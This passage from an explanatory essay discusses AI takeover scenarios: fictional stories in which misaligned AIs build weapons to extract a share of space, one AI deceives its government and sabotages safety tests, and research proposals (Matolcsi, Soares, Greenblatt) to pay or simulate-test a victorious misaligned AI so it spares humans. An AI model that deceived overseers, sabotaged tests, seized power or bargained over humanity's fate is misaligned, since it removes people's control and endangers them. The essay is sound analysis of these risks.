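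The split is also lopsided if Elara-3 values all galaxies equally and a war would destroy 72% of the prize. Elara-3 would then expect about 25% from fighting, and its rivals about 3%. The Nash solution would give each side half of the 72% saved by avoiding war, which would bring Elara-3's share to about 61%. By settling for 25%, Elara-3 lets its rivals have all of that 72%.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 might have done so well because they could threaten what Elara-3 cared about, while Elara-3 had little it could threaten in return. Some of their pressure was not strictly a threat, since they were ready to attempt a takeover if no deal was possible. But Agent-4 had also built up its forces partly to strengthen its negotiating position. If Elara-3 had been an AI that never rewarded arming for leverage, Agent-4 would have had less reason to arm so many countries.

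Elara-3 may also have overestimated its rivals. The 10% was the rivals' own figure, from before America's restraint made a world war less likely. If Elara-3 had thought a fight had a 75% chance of ending in takeover or ruin, 25% would have matched what it expected to get by fighting. But Veld writes that the misaligned AIs would probably lose an all-out conflict and that they asked for more than was "fair", which suggests Elara-3 knew it was the stronger party.

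### Which humans the deals serve

Elara-3 is aligned with the United States and, to a lesser extent, its allies. The closest allies in Veld's scenario are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. Together with the United States they have about a tenth of the world's population. These allies vote on a few major decisions about AI, but the American members of the oversight committee keep control of the rest.

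Only the highest levels of the American government know that the AIs have divided space. According to Veld, the other governments consent because they misunderstand what Consensus-1 will enforce, cannot see through much more intelligent AIs, and have no other way to avoid war. The Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes later fall, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Their citizens may benefit from the 25%, though nobody asked them whether to give up the other 75%.

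*AI 2027* shows how hard it would be to warn a government whose own AI was deceiving it. American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. It agrees to use older Chinese AIs to run tests that Safer-4 designed, but the tests find nothing wrong. DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it runs security in China's data centres. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't help, because China wouldn't trust one built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs could tamper with their own.

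Power is concentrated within the United States too. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 takes orders from a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The committee discusses whether the AI should serve all humans or only Americans, and mostly avoids deciding. The rockets leave before anyone has settled who will own humanity's part of space.

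How much humanity gets also depends on whom the aligned AI serves. Safer-4 gives DeepCent-2 a few percent of the universe in exchange for helping America prevail over another group of humans. An AI that served everyone equally would have had to consider what Chinese people wanted. It might have kept those galaxies, or it might have decided that democracy in China was worth giving them up.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes the endings of *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". That description makes even the ending in which an aligned AI wins most of space an outcome to avoid. The new scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its central deal, the governments of the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and they delay superhuman AI until 2040 while researchers in many countries work openly on alignment.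 Kokotajlo says in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that verification is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

Kokotajlo also warns that computing power would keep growing during any long pause, so if the agreement failed after ten years, the race could restart with ten or a hundred times as many computers. In *AI 2040*, countries therefore arrange for data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. Veld's treaty reduces the same danger by making new chips that can run only Consensus-1. The project's members put the chance of anything like their recommended deal at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even with such a deal there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

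### Doubts about Veld's deal

Veld presents the events he considers most likely, while Kokotajlo and another colleague, Eli Lifland, agree only that they are plausible. In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo calls the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his team runs. But he thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. The chance of winning everything supports the objection that Elara-3 gave away too much, while the risk of war supports its decision to settle.

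Veld thinks the deal could plausibly hold or collapse, and finds it hard to say which is more likely. If it collapsed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. He says he wrote the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model, so the successful ending is not evidence that such deals usually succeed.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's website pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that their weapons exist while keeping them hidden. If they reveal where a stockpile is, the United States can destroy it, but if they reveal nothing, Elara-3 has reason to suspect a bluff. They might show Elara-3 a few weapons and let it estimate the rest. In the scenario, Elara-3 already suspects what they have, but Veld doesn't explain how it becomes sure enough to give up three quarters of space.

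The same reader asked why other countries would sign a treaty they didn't understand. Those countries might well wonder why the United States was giving up its lead. Veld has a partial answer, since many of them had been demanding this halt, and the AIs they relied on told them to accept it. But a government that distrusted the United States enough to reject its inspections might also distrust its concession.

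Another reader doubted that humans would stay in charge once Consensus-1 managed the world's computers, because the oversight committee couldn't check its decisions and would end up approving whatever it proposed. In *AI 2027* this loss of control is part of the design, because a successor that obeyed later human orders couldn't bind the United States to the deal. People would therefore have to decide whether the terms are good enough to give up the power to change them.

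A third objection was that the story leaves out a war over chips. Countries falling behind might bomb the factories that make advanced chips, even if this slowed their own progress. The reader also thought that today's chips might be enough to build superhuman AI, though somewhat more slowly. In that case, hidden computers would be much more dangerous to the treaty, and the treaty would be weakest during the year spent waiting for new chips.

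In the story, four hospital deaths caused by an AI add to existing anger about unemployment and help push the government into action. One reader objected that people would forget such deaths within days, and cited surveys in which AI ranked among the least important political issues. Veld's scenario openly assumes a somewhat more competent government than *AI 2027* does. Without that assumption, Elaris might not get the computing power that lets Elara-3 overtake its rivals, and Agent-4 would have little reason to offer it anything.

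### What can be learned from a scenario

Writing out a plan step by step can expose problems that a general argument hides. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that policy proposals are more likely to contain hidden contradictions if nobody has worked through them in a concrete case. Veld's scenario exposed such problems to its author's colleagues. Kokotajlo writes that he hadn't carefully considered how two different misaligned AIs might cooperate after a theft of weights. He also admits that Agent-4 accepting its shutdown without a fight was a flaw in *AI 2027*.

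A scenario can't show how likely its events are. A story that depends on ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has an 11% chance of happening as written. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027* but acknowledge that it depicts one of many possible futures. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending to describe a more hopeful outcome as well.

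Veld's story gives each side reasons to want a deal, but it contains no calculation that leads to 50%, 25% and 25%. Its vivid details can make those numbers look better supported than they are. He could have given Elara-3 80% of space and changed almost nothing else in the plot. The scenario is more informative about the order of events. For example, it shows why the AIs would need to stop Elara-3's growth before they could rely on a successor.

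Both scenarios end with Consensus-1, but this is weak evidence that real AIs would choose such a solution. Veld says he took the idea from *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped shape both stories. A group that started from different assumptions might have found another way to enforce the deal, or none.

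## Whether a misaligned AI that has won could be paid to spare humans

In the published scenarios where people keep part of space, an aligned AI bargains for it. Humans are in a much worse position if the misaligned AI has already won. No one can fight it or make it a credible offer, so it loses nothing by taking everything. Humans survive only if it prefers that, or if it expects a reward from somewhere it does not control.

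### How little it would cost M

By Ord's figures, leaving humans the whole solar system would deprive M of about 10⁻²⁰ of all reachable resources. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the small size of a loss is no reason for an AI to accept it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight it could collect by leaving a gap for light to reach Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, which he would not send to a stranger just because he could afford it.

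The comparison is more extreme if M owns everything it can reach. Earth's sunlight is then 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of its income, and that fraction of Arnault's fortune is less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. But M can still use the sunlight, so it does better to keep it if it gets nothing in return.

Yudkowsky limits his claim to AIs that "don't care about you", a phrase a reader quoted in the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the essay. If M cares about humans even slightly, it matters a great deal that sparing them takes so few resources. Suppose M would give up a trillionth of everything to keep humanity alive. That is a hundred million times the Sun's output, so M would leave humans the solar system. But it would not wait for them, because a ten-year delay would lose it two billionths of everything, two thousand times more than it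 is willing to give up. Slight concern is therefore enough only if M can spare people without slowing down.

### Payment from a future in which alignment succeeded

If the misaligned AI has no concern for humans at all, someone would have to pay it to spare them. The proposed payers are people in a different future where alignment succeeded.

Suppose that, before anyone builds superhuman AI, there is a 10% chance that an aligned AI will win and a 90% chance that M will. If the aligned AI wins, the surviving humans could devote a small part of space to M's calculations, provided that M would have spared its humans if it had won. The survivors and the victorious M can never exchange a message, so each must predict what the other would do. Researchers call this acausal trade because neither side causes the other to act.

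Let p be the chance of an aligned outcome, s the share of resources that the survivors offer, and c the share that M gives up by sparing humans. A resource-hungry M that counts both futures gains p × s on average and loses (1 − p) × c. It should spare humans if

p/(1 − p) × s > c.

When the odds are 1 to 9, the offer must be more than nine times the cost. These are the smallest offers that would work, as fractions of everything the survivors own:

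| Odds of an aligned outcome | M loses only the Sun's output | M leaves Earth a year late | M leaves ten years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 to 9 | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 to a million | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1 to ten billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | More than everything | More than everything |

Survivors could afford the Sun at almost any odds. They could afford a delay only if alignment had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

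### Matolcsi's simulations

The best-known way to make such an offer is to make M doubt that its victory is real. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. Nick Bostrom later discussed it briefly in his book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". Matolcsi thought nobody had written down the strongest version, so he set it out in detail.

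In this proposal, a civilisation that has built an aligned AI and settled a large part of the universe simulates many worlds that are about to build superhuman AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that is just capable enough to take over its world and has not yet built anything much smarter. If computers could not run convincing enough simulations, the civilisation could use real planets with a fake sky, let life evolve there, and watch with tiny robots.

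When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does next. To earn a reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite itself so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes much smarter or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it does not, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

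Suppose M takes over the real Earth. It knows that successful civilisations might run such tests, and it cannot tell whether it is in one. If it spares humans, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. Once M has bound itself to spare them, it can set out to conquer the universe. It will eventually become confident that its world is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much of space, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

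Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed. He would still give it two planets if it left some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran faithful copies of their minds in a virtual world. An AI that improved life on Earth in ways people welcomed could earn ten more planets.

Running these tests would create worlds full of people who might suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors or unconscious copies instead or, if that isn't possible, to give everyone involved a good afterlife. The AI might be conscious too, and he wants it to end up glad that it existed, even if it fails the test.

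The number of simulations doesn't change the total reward that the survivors must offer. If each successful future contains N simulations, the odds that M is in one are pN to 1 − p. With a reward of r for each simulation, M should spare humans if pNr > (1 − p)c. Since Nr is the total the survivors give, this is the same condition as before. At odds of 1 to 9, the reward for a single simulation has to be more than nine planets for each planet M gives up, so Matolcsi's ten are just enough. With a thousand simulations, M would think it 99% likely that it was in one, and the reward for each could be about a hundredth of a planet.

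### What Soares's objections rule out

Matolcsi was answering an earlier essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, who argued that no clever use of decision theory, the study of rational choice, would save people from an AI they had failed to align. Soares pointed out that humans with today's technology could not build a simulation that would fool such an AI. They also could not get half the universe from M by promising its simulated copies less than half. They could not bargain with resources that M itself had given them, because M would do better to keep everything. M would also have good reason to ignore threats to make its copies suffer.

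Matolcsi accepts these points but thinks none of them applies to his proposal. The simulators are a far more advanced civilisation, they give more than they ask for, and the resources come from a future that M never controlled. He also designed the offer so that an AI gains by being simulated even if it refuses, which should keep the offer from counting as a threat.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar reply in the discussion under Matolcsi's essay. He thought Soares had good arguments against M spending a large fraction of its resources on humans, but wrote as if they also ruled out a tiny fraction. At odds of 1 to 9, the survivors would have to give up four and a half times everything they own in exchange for half of M's universe, but only about nine planets in exchange for one.

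Soares's first reply to the proposal also assumed that M would have to give up the whole universe. He imagined that humans survived in one future out of a billion and ran a trillion simulations there, so that M thought itself a thousand times more likely to be simulated than real. He argued that M would still get more by seizing the universe in front of it, even if those survivors gave it everything they had. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi was asking M for only one planet. Soares agreed that this made the deal worthwhile for M if the survivors could give it enough in return, but he doubted that they could or would.

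### Whether M would count the payment

The bargain requires M to value something that happens outside the future it can see. This is easiest if M wants as many calculations as possible anywhere, and if other futures are as real as its own. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, so there might be branches where alignment succeeded as well as branches where M won. M would then care about calculations in both.

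If only one future is real, M knows after winning that no survivors exist to pay it. It would spare humans only if it followed the policy that had looked best before it knew who would win. Greenblatt thinks an AI with the right decision theory would follow that policy. One of Matolcsi's readers said that he cares only about the real world and saw no reason to act as if he cared about anything else, and M could take the same view.

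Simulations could persuade some AIs that would reject a purely acausal offer. An M that cares only about its own world still has to consider that this world might be a simulated test, with real planets outside it. Matolcsi agrees that, for an ideal reasoner, running a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each is no better than making one prediction and giving ten million planets. But the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner. He also treats it as a real possibility that the AI would refuse to give up a planet it can see for a reward from simulators it has never met.

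Matolcsi thinks M is unlikely to be able to tell that its world is real, because simulators could tamper with a young AI's senses and even its reasoning, and the AI couldn't know what computers existed outside its world. Several readers thought that fooling even a new superintelligence would be extremely hard. One warned that other powerful AIs might retaliate against anyone who tried.

Prediction is also difficult because sparing humans costs M the most during the takeover and soon afterwards, when, as Greenblatt pointed out, M is worst at predicting what survivors elsewhere would do. If M's early choices don't depend on whether the survivors would pay, paying gains them nothing. A rough estimate could be enough, however. If M thinks there is an even chance that the survivors will pay, they have to offer twice as much, and at odds of 1 to 9 they have to offer 18 times the cost. Matolcsi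 says he wrote his essay mainly to give a future AI evidence that some people really want to pay.

M could also keep people alive until it was smart enough to tell whether a payment was coming, then kill them if it wasn't. Matolcsi would therefore reward only AIs that commit to sparing people before they can tell. But M would then have to build successors that reliably kept its commitment, which is itself an alignment problem. Matolcsi thinks M would have to solve that problem anyway before it could safely build anything smarter than itself.

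### How often alignment succeeds

Soares argues that a person's 20% estimate for alignment reflects their own uncertainty and is little evidence of how many futures go well. The problem may be so easy that nearly every future succeeds or so hard that almost none does. If success required 75 fair coin tosses to come up the right way, the odds would be about 1 to 4 × 10²². Humans in the futures that succeeded could not then buy a single star from the misaligned AI, even with everything they owned.

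Matolcsi replies that the payers don't have to come from a future that split from this one recently. If history had gone differently two hundred years ago, other people might have solved alignment and chosen to run the same simulations. Soares agrees that going back even fifty years makes success much easier, because small accidents change who is born. But he adds that survivors from such a distant branch would have an enormous number of failed worlds to consider, and less reason to care about any one of them.

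Greenblatt gave a rough argument that the odds could not be nearly as low as one in 2⁷⁵. Suppose a researcher's career lowers the chance of a takeover by one in ten billion, and a tiny accident 35 years ago determined whether that person was born. Similar accidents could have produced another person who made as much difference, so at least about one in ten billion of the futures that could have followed from that time should go well. Someone who thought a career in AI safety achieved less than that might do more good by buying mosquito nets. These odds are still too low for most purposes. The last row of the table shows that survivors could pay for the Sun's output but not make up for even one year's delay.

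Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could make M less sure that success was impossible by including worlds whose people were less competent than the simulators had been. M could then not conclude from seeing a badly prepared humanity that no better-prepared one existed.

Soares also doubted that survivors would know which AI to pay. One M might want paperclips and another might want gold obelisks, and the survivors could not tell which had killed the people they hoped to save. This matters less in a simulation, because the simulators can ask the simulated AI what it wants. Soares then argued that simulators would mostly produce AIs of kinds that never arise in reality, so a real M could recognise that it was real. Matolcsi answered that M would be no better than the simulators at judging which kinds were realistic. Soares later conceded that his argument was wrong.

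### Whether survivors would pay

Humans who survive might not pay, because they will already be out of danger by the time they can. Matolcsi worries that a million years from now, he might decide that ten planets could hold more happy lives than the one planet the misaligned AI would spare. Soares thought survivors might well keep their resources, since in his view one big flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones.

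Only a few people would need to disagree. Matolcsi points out that if everyone now alive received an equal part of space, eighty people would own about a hundred-millionth of it. He thinks M would lose no more than that from a year's delay, even if alien civilisations were expanding towards Earth and claimed whatever M reached too late. At odds of 1 to 9, the survivors would need to give at least nine times as much, or the shares of about 720 donors.

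Some of Matolcsi's readers doubted that anyone today could bind those donors. One compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books, which he ignores as an adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult would probably honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on toys. The reader answered that keeping such a vow seems cheap only because people today soon run out of good uses for extra money, and that future people who valued every galaxy equally would mind losing one just as much however many they had.

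Others advised Matolcsi not to promise anything specific, because an AI known to make acausal deals might also attract acausal threats. He accepted this advice and softened his commitment. He says that if he is alive after alignment succeeds, he will argue for the scheme and put a significant part of his own resources into it, unless someone finds a serious reason not to.

Survivors would also refuse to support some goals. If M wanted to create suffering, giving it ten planets would be an atrocity. Matolcsi would look for a substitute that M liked as much. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might accept thirty planets of robot foxes instead of ten with real ones. Some Ms would accept no substitute, so they would have no reason to spare anyone.

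Greenblatt thinks survivors might pay as members of an insurance pool. For example, suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to a misaligned AI. Their inhabitants agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the other planets' AIs to spare their creators. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose control, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. If each would give a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction, the agreement is well worth it for all of them.

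Soares replied that a civilisation that could tell it was competent would not want to insure one as reckless as ours, just as a health insurer would not want to cover a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour. The planets' failures would probably also be correlated, because whatever makes alignment hard for one is likely to make it hard for the others. Greenblatt answered that civilisations would want to join before they knew which kind they were, and that the successful ones might still honour an agreement they would have made then. He conservatively estimated that evolved life controls about 1% of everything and spends a millionth of that on saving others. By the formula above, this would cover a delay of about fifty years.

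### Rival bidders

M can accept the offer for Earth even if it also gets a better one, because it has more than enough planets for both. For example, an AI in another future might give M two planets' worth of calculations in return for one planet of staples. Another bidder is a problem only if it wants Earth or its people in particular, and Matolcsi expects few others to want them as much as humans do.

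One of Matolcsi's readers suggested that M could outbid the survivors by running simulations of its own. After winning, M would reward simulated young AIs for ignoring humans, and if alignment rarely succeeded, it would have far more resources for this than the survivors had. Matolcsi replied that M would have to offer larger rewards as well as run more simulations. It would be using its own resources to persuade its earlier self not to give up one planet, and an AI that valued every planet equally would gain nothing by using more than one planet's worth of resources.

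Soares came to think a simpler trade was more likely. M could record people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy the records. The aliens would be in the same universe, so the trade would not require simulations or predictions about another future. Some aliens might buy human minds out of kindness and give them a good life, but others might have strange or cruel uses for them. He therefore expected most people to die, and thought anything else would be weird rather than nice. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than trade to save humans. His "wild guess" was a 35% chance that insurance schemes would matter, assuming kindness alone was not already enough.

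Recording brains would also let M avoid most of the delay, since it could use the whole Earth as a factory and bring people back later. Matolcsi would give M ten planets for leaving people physically alive and only two for virtual copies, which gives M some reason to leave them alive. But the difference is only eight planets, and by Ord's figures M would lose several galaxies from a single year's delay.

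### Why payment could hardly buy a large share

Payment would do little for people who stood in M's way during the takeover. Suppose that M would lose five of its ten planets by killing half of humanity, but would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. If M's world is real, that point is worth about 200 million galaxies. Even if M thinks its world has only a one in a thousand chance of being real, it expects to gain far more than it loses by killing them. Matolcsi accepts this, and quotes Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

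Payment could not give humans a large share of space either, because the survivors would have to compensate M for every galaxy it gave up. Suppose humans win in one possible future out of ten, so that they control 10% of all resources on average. If the survivors in that future gave M everything they owned, M could give up at most a ninth of its resources in the other nine without losing out. Humans would then have nothing in the first future and about 11% in each of the others, which is still 10% on average. Trade can move resources from one future to another, but it can't increase the average unless the two sides value different things.

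This is still an excellent trade for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive. If every premise held, it would raise the chance of survival from 10% to nearly 100% and take almost nothing from the survivors. But it gives up ten planets to save one, which at these odds is at best a break-even deal for someone who thinks ten planets of happy people are ten times as good as one. Matolcsi calls it a bad deal from that point of view, but he supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

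An AI with satiable preferences might be an exception. For an M that wants only to survive, Matolcsi suggests a different set of rewards. Simulators would guarantee M's survival if it handed power to an AI that was aligned with humans and would also protect M. They would give M a 50% chance of survival if it kept power but spared people, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. Suppose M is 90% sure that it is being tested, and that handing over power in the real world would leave it a 95% chance of survival. By handing over power, which would give humans almost everything, M would have a 99.5% chance of survival, compared with 55% if it kept power and spared people.

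Greenblatt objected that an AI so easily influenced by simulations would receive similar demands from everyone able to run them, and that humans would have to compete with the others for whatever it gave up. Matolcsi agreed that this version would probably fail, but kept it in the essay in case humans were the first simulators M thought of.

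## What partial success at alignment is worth

Even payments from other futures require someone to succeed at alignment in some future. When each AI has only a 10% chance of being aligned, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a large population of AIs to a single winner. How much better the population is depends on how people value resources and how often AIs go to war.

### One AI or many

A single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned gives humans a 10% chance of getting everything and a 90% chance of getting nothing. A population of AIs in which about a tenth are aligned gives humans a guaranteed tenth of resources, if aligned AIs get a share equal to their fraction of the population. If value is proportional to resources and having everything is worth 1, both cases are worth 0.1. If value grows with the square root of resources, the single AI is still worth 0.1, but the guaranteed tenth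 is worth 0.32. If only survival matters and any aligned AI can secure it, humans have a 10% chance of surviving with the single AI and almost a 100% chance with the population.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if AIs fought often enough, humans might be safer taking a one-time gamble on a single AI. Suppose the population has a chance q of ending in a war that leaves humans nothing. The population is then worth 0.32 × (1 − q) to someone with square-root values, which is more than the single AI's 0.1 as long as q is below about 68%. If only survival counts, the limit is 90%. Someone who values every galaxy equally should prefer the single AI if q is above zero.

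These limits apply to a very large population. With only a few AIs, there is a good chance that none is aligned:

| Number of AIs | Worth if value is proportional to resources | Worth if value is the square root of resources | Chance that at least one is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 65% |
| Very many | 0.10 | 0.32 | Almost 100% |

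With three AIs, someone with square-root values should prefer the single AI once the chance of a ruinous war exceeds 39%.

The advantage of a population over a single AI also shrinks as alignment becomes more reliable. If each AI has a chance p of being aligned, a single AI is worth p and a very large population is worth √p. The population is therefore still the better choice if it adds a chance of ruin below 1 − √p, which is 68% when p is 10%, 29% when p is 50%, and 5% when p is 90%.

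### When all the AIs fail together

All of this assumes that one AI's alignment is independent of another's. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that the AIs of a given period will probably all be aligned to about the same degree. He expects developers to train their general systems in much the same way, copying one another even when a method has known safety problems. He also expects companies to adapt these systems to particular jobs, but he thinks this only directs an AI to a task without changing its ultimate goals. He concludes that an aligned AI should never have to bargain with a misaligned one, because the two should never exist at the same time. Aligned AIs that serve different people might still have to bargain, but he considers that much less risky.

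If he is right, the case of A, M1 and M2 will not arise, and a population is no better than a single AI. Partial correlation has a smaller effect. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, with an 80% chance that all AIs turn out the same way and a 20% chance that their outcomes are independent. A very large population is then worth 0.14 to someone with square-root values, compared with 0.32 if the outcomes were certain to be independent, and humans have a 28% chance of survival.

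One critic replied that alignment depends heavily on later training, which will differ greatly between AIs built for different tasks. Developers who share their algorithms might still produce AIs with different goals. Hubinger's answer applies to AIs that pursue a fairly coherent goal of their own before anyone adapts them, and he is unsure when that will be true. Somebody could also deliberately retrain an aligned AI to do harm.

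Correlation also affects how much warning people get. Hubinger argues that misaligned AIs with the same goals could all wait until they were sure of winning, because none would fear an AI with other goals acting first. In a mixed population, a misaligned AI might act too early and alert people to the danger. His critic expects smaller warnings in either case, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money.

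### When a minority gets nothing

Guaranteeing that a tenth of the AIs are aligned secures a tenth of the resources for humans only if such a small minority can keep its share. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humans could survive if a "critical mass" of AIs were aligned, but they don't say how large it would have to be. Suppose each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, and aligned AIs get nothing unless they make up at least a quarter of the population. A single AI then gives humans a 10% chance of getting a share. With four AIs the chance rises to 34%, because one aligned AI is enough. With ten it falls to 7%, because at least three must be aligned, and with a hundred it is about one in 75,000. When each AI's chance of being aligned is lower than the share required, a few AIs may be better than one, but a very large population will almost certainly have too few aligned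 AIs.

If alignment succeeds 40% of the time instead, a larger population of AIs helps. Humans have a 40% chance with one AI, 83% with ten, and more than 99% with a hundred. People who disagree about whether many AIs are safer may therefore really disagree about whether alignment will succeed often enough to pass the threshold.

Nobody knows where the threshold is, and it may not be a single number. A party with 2% of all power can decide a contest between two evenly matched rivals, whereas one with 25% can be powerless against a merged majority. Even then, a majority that would lose something by fighting has a reason to make a deal, so the minority gets nothing only if it can do no damage. If a war would destroy a tenth of the resources and the two sides split the savings equally, a minority that was sure to lose the war gets 5% of everything. For someone who values resources by the square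 root of their share, that is worth 0.22, which is still better than the single AI.

A may also concede more than its weakness requires. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Elara-3 settles for 25% of space when it could expect up to 90% from a fight. If an A with a tenth of all power gave up the same proportion, it would keep 2.8%. Someone who values each galaxy equally would consider that much worse than the single AI, but someone with square-root values would prefer it as long as A kept more than 1%.

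### A tenth of the weight in every AI

In the other kind of partial success, every AI gives human interests some weight, say 10%, and gives the other 90% to a goal of its own. Suppose one such AI controls all resources and values each additional unit for its own goal as much as the last. If it also values each additional unit for humans as much as the last, humans get nothing, because a unit adds 0.9 to the AI's utility if it keeps it and only 0.1 if it gives it away.

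Humans do better if the AI thinks the benefit to them grows with the square root of their share, x. It then maximises 0.1√x + 0.9(1 − x), and gives humans about 0.3% of everything, or some 60 million galaxies by Ord's count. The gift grows much faster than the weight:

| Weight on human interests | Share the AI gives humans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 67% | Everything |

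An AI could care far less about humans and still have reason to protect them. If most of the 10% depends on whether humans survive, the AI would lose nearly a tenth of its possible utility by killing them. It would lose far less by sparing the solar system, even if that delayed its expansion by ten years.

The weight has to be on the right thing, though. An AI could give 10% weight to human contentment and keep everyone sedated, or give 10% weight to the existence of human minds and store them as recordings. A developer who measured only how much weight the AI gave to "humans" would count both as partial successes.

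### Who pays when several AIs care a little

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats care for humans as a public good among several AIs. When one AI gives humans something, every AI that cares about them benefits, so each would rather leave the giving to the others.

Suppose ten AIs each own a tenth of all resources and give human interests 10% weight, and that value for humans grows as the square root of humans' share of resources. Each AI gives its remaining weight to a different goal, which only its own resources serve. If the AIs decide separately, they give humans a total of 0.3% of all resources, because no AI gains by giving more. But when one AI gives more, all ten value the benefit to humans, and only the giver loses resources. If they could make a binding agreement, they would all do best by giving humans a total of 31%.

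Cooperation makes an even bigger difference if the AIs value human resources in proportion to quantity. Acting separately, the ten AIs would give humans nothing, but together they should give humans everything, because they would gain a total of 10 × 0.1 = 1 from each unit they gave up and lose only 0.9. Each AI would end up with a utility of 0.1 instead of 0.09.

This requires ten different private goals and one shared idea of what is good for humans. If all ten AIs had the same private goal, they would act like a single AI and give only 0.3% in the square-root case. Variety in the misaligned part of AIs' goals could therefore be good for humans, as long as they all share the same aligned part.

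Protection can fail for the same reason that gifts do. Suppose twenty AIs each put 90% weight on their own project and 10% on what humans value, and each could speed up its project by 1% using methods that destroy a twentieth of what humans value. By its own measure, each gains 0.9% and loses 0.5%, so it goes ahead. If all twenty do this, humans lose everything and each AI ends up about 9% worse off. One AI with the same weights and control of everything would never do this. Twenty capable AIs would have a strong reason to agree on a ban, but they would have to solve the commitment problem first.

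One AI that cares too little about humans can make the arrangement fail. An AI that gives human interests a weight of 10% gains by handing over a unit only if humans benefit from it more than nine times as much as its own project would. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* derives a minimum weight of this form. In its model, if any AI that holds resources is at or below the minimum, the human share falls to a low level within a finite time. Selection among different versions of the AIs makes cooperation end sooner on the paper's illustrated path.

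This could happen through differences in growth. Suppose generous AIs grow by 9% a year, because they give some of their output to humans, and a selfish one that starts with 1% of all resources grows by 10%. After about 500 years, the selfish AI would have as many resources as all the others combined. Generous AIs could postpone their larger gifts until everyone had finished expanding, but they would still have to keep people alive in the meantime.

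Human-aligned AIs could also punish AIs that don't share. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies this in a simulated farming economy, where language-model agents grow hops and barley and must trade to make beer. Each agent decides how much of its output to share with humans and how much to invest in expansion, then revises its written principles for the next round. The paper examines whether agents that enforce sharing can keep the group aligned, as people who punish selfishness can keep a human group cooperative. Simulations in which a uniform population gradually drifts only partly support this idea.

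Competition can raise the human share if humans still supply something the AIs need. In the mutualism paper, competing AIs raise their offers to humans until the winner is no better off than the losers. This would help people who run chip factories and power stations, but only while the AIs can't replace them.

### Advice from several misaligned AIs

AIs that are misaligned in different ways might also serve people well while people still make the decisions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AIs about treatment. Each AI wants patients to recover but also favours one company's drugs. None is aligned with the doctor, but if every drug company is represented, their biases cancel out and the average of their goals is the doctor's own goal.

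Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, plus a constant, is always within a small ε of the user's utility, with utilities running from 0 to 1. Each AI first commits to a fixed way of answering, as a company does when it releases a trained model. The user sees how all the AIs will behave, talks to them and chooses an action. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the user does at most 2ε worse than with one perfectly aligned AI. This version of the proof requires that an aligned AI could have led the user to the best action.

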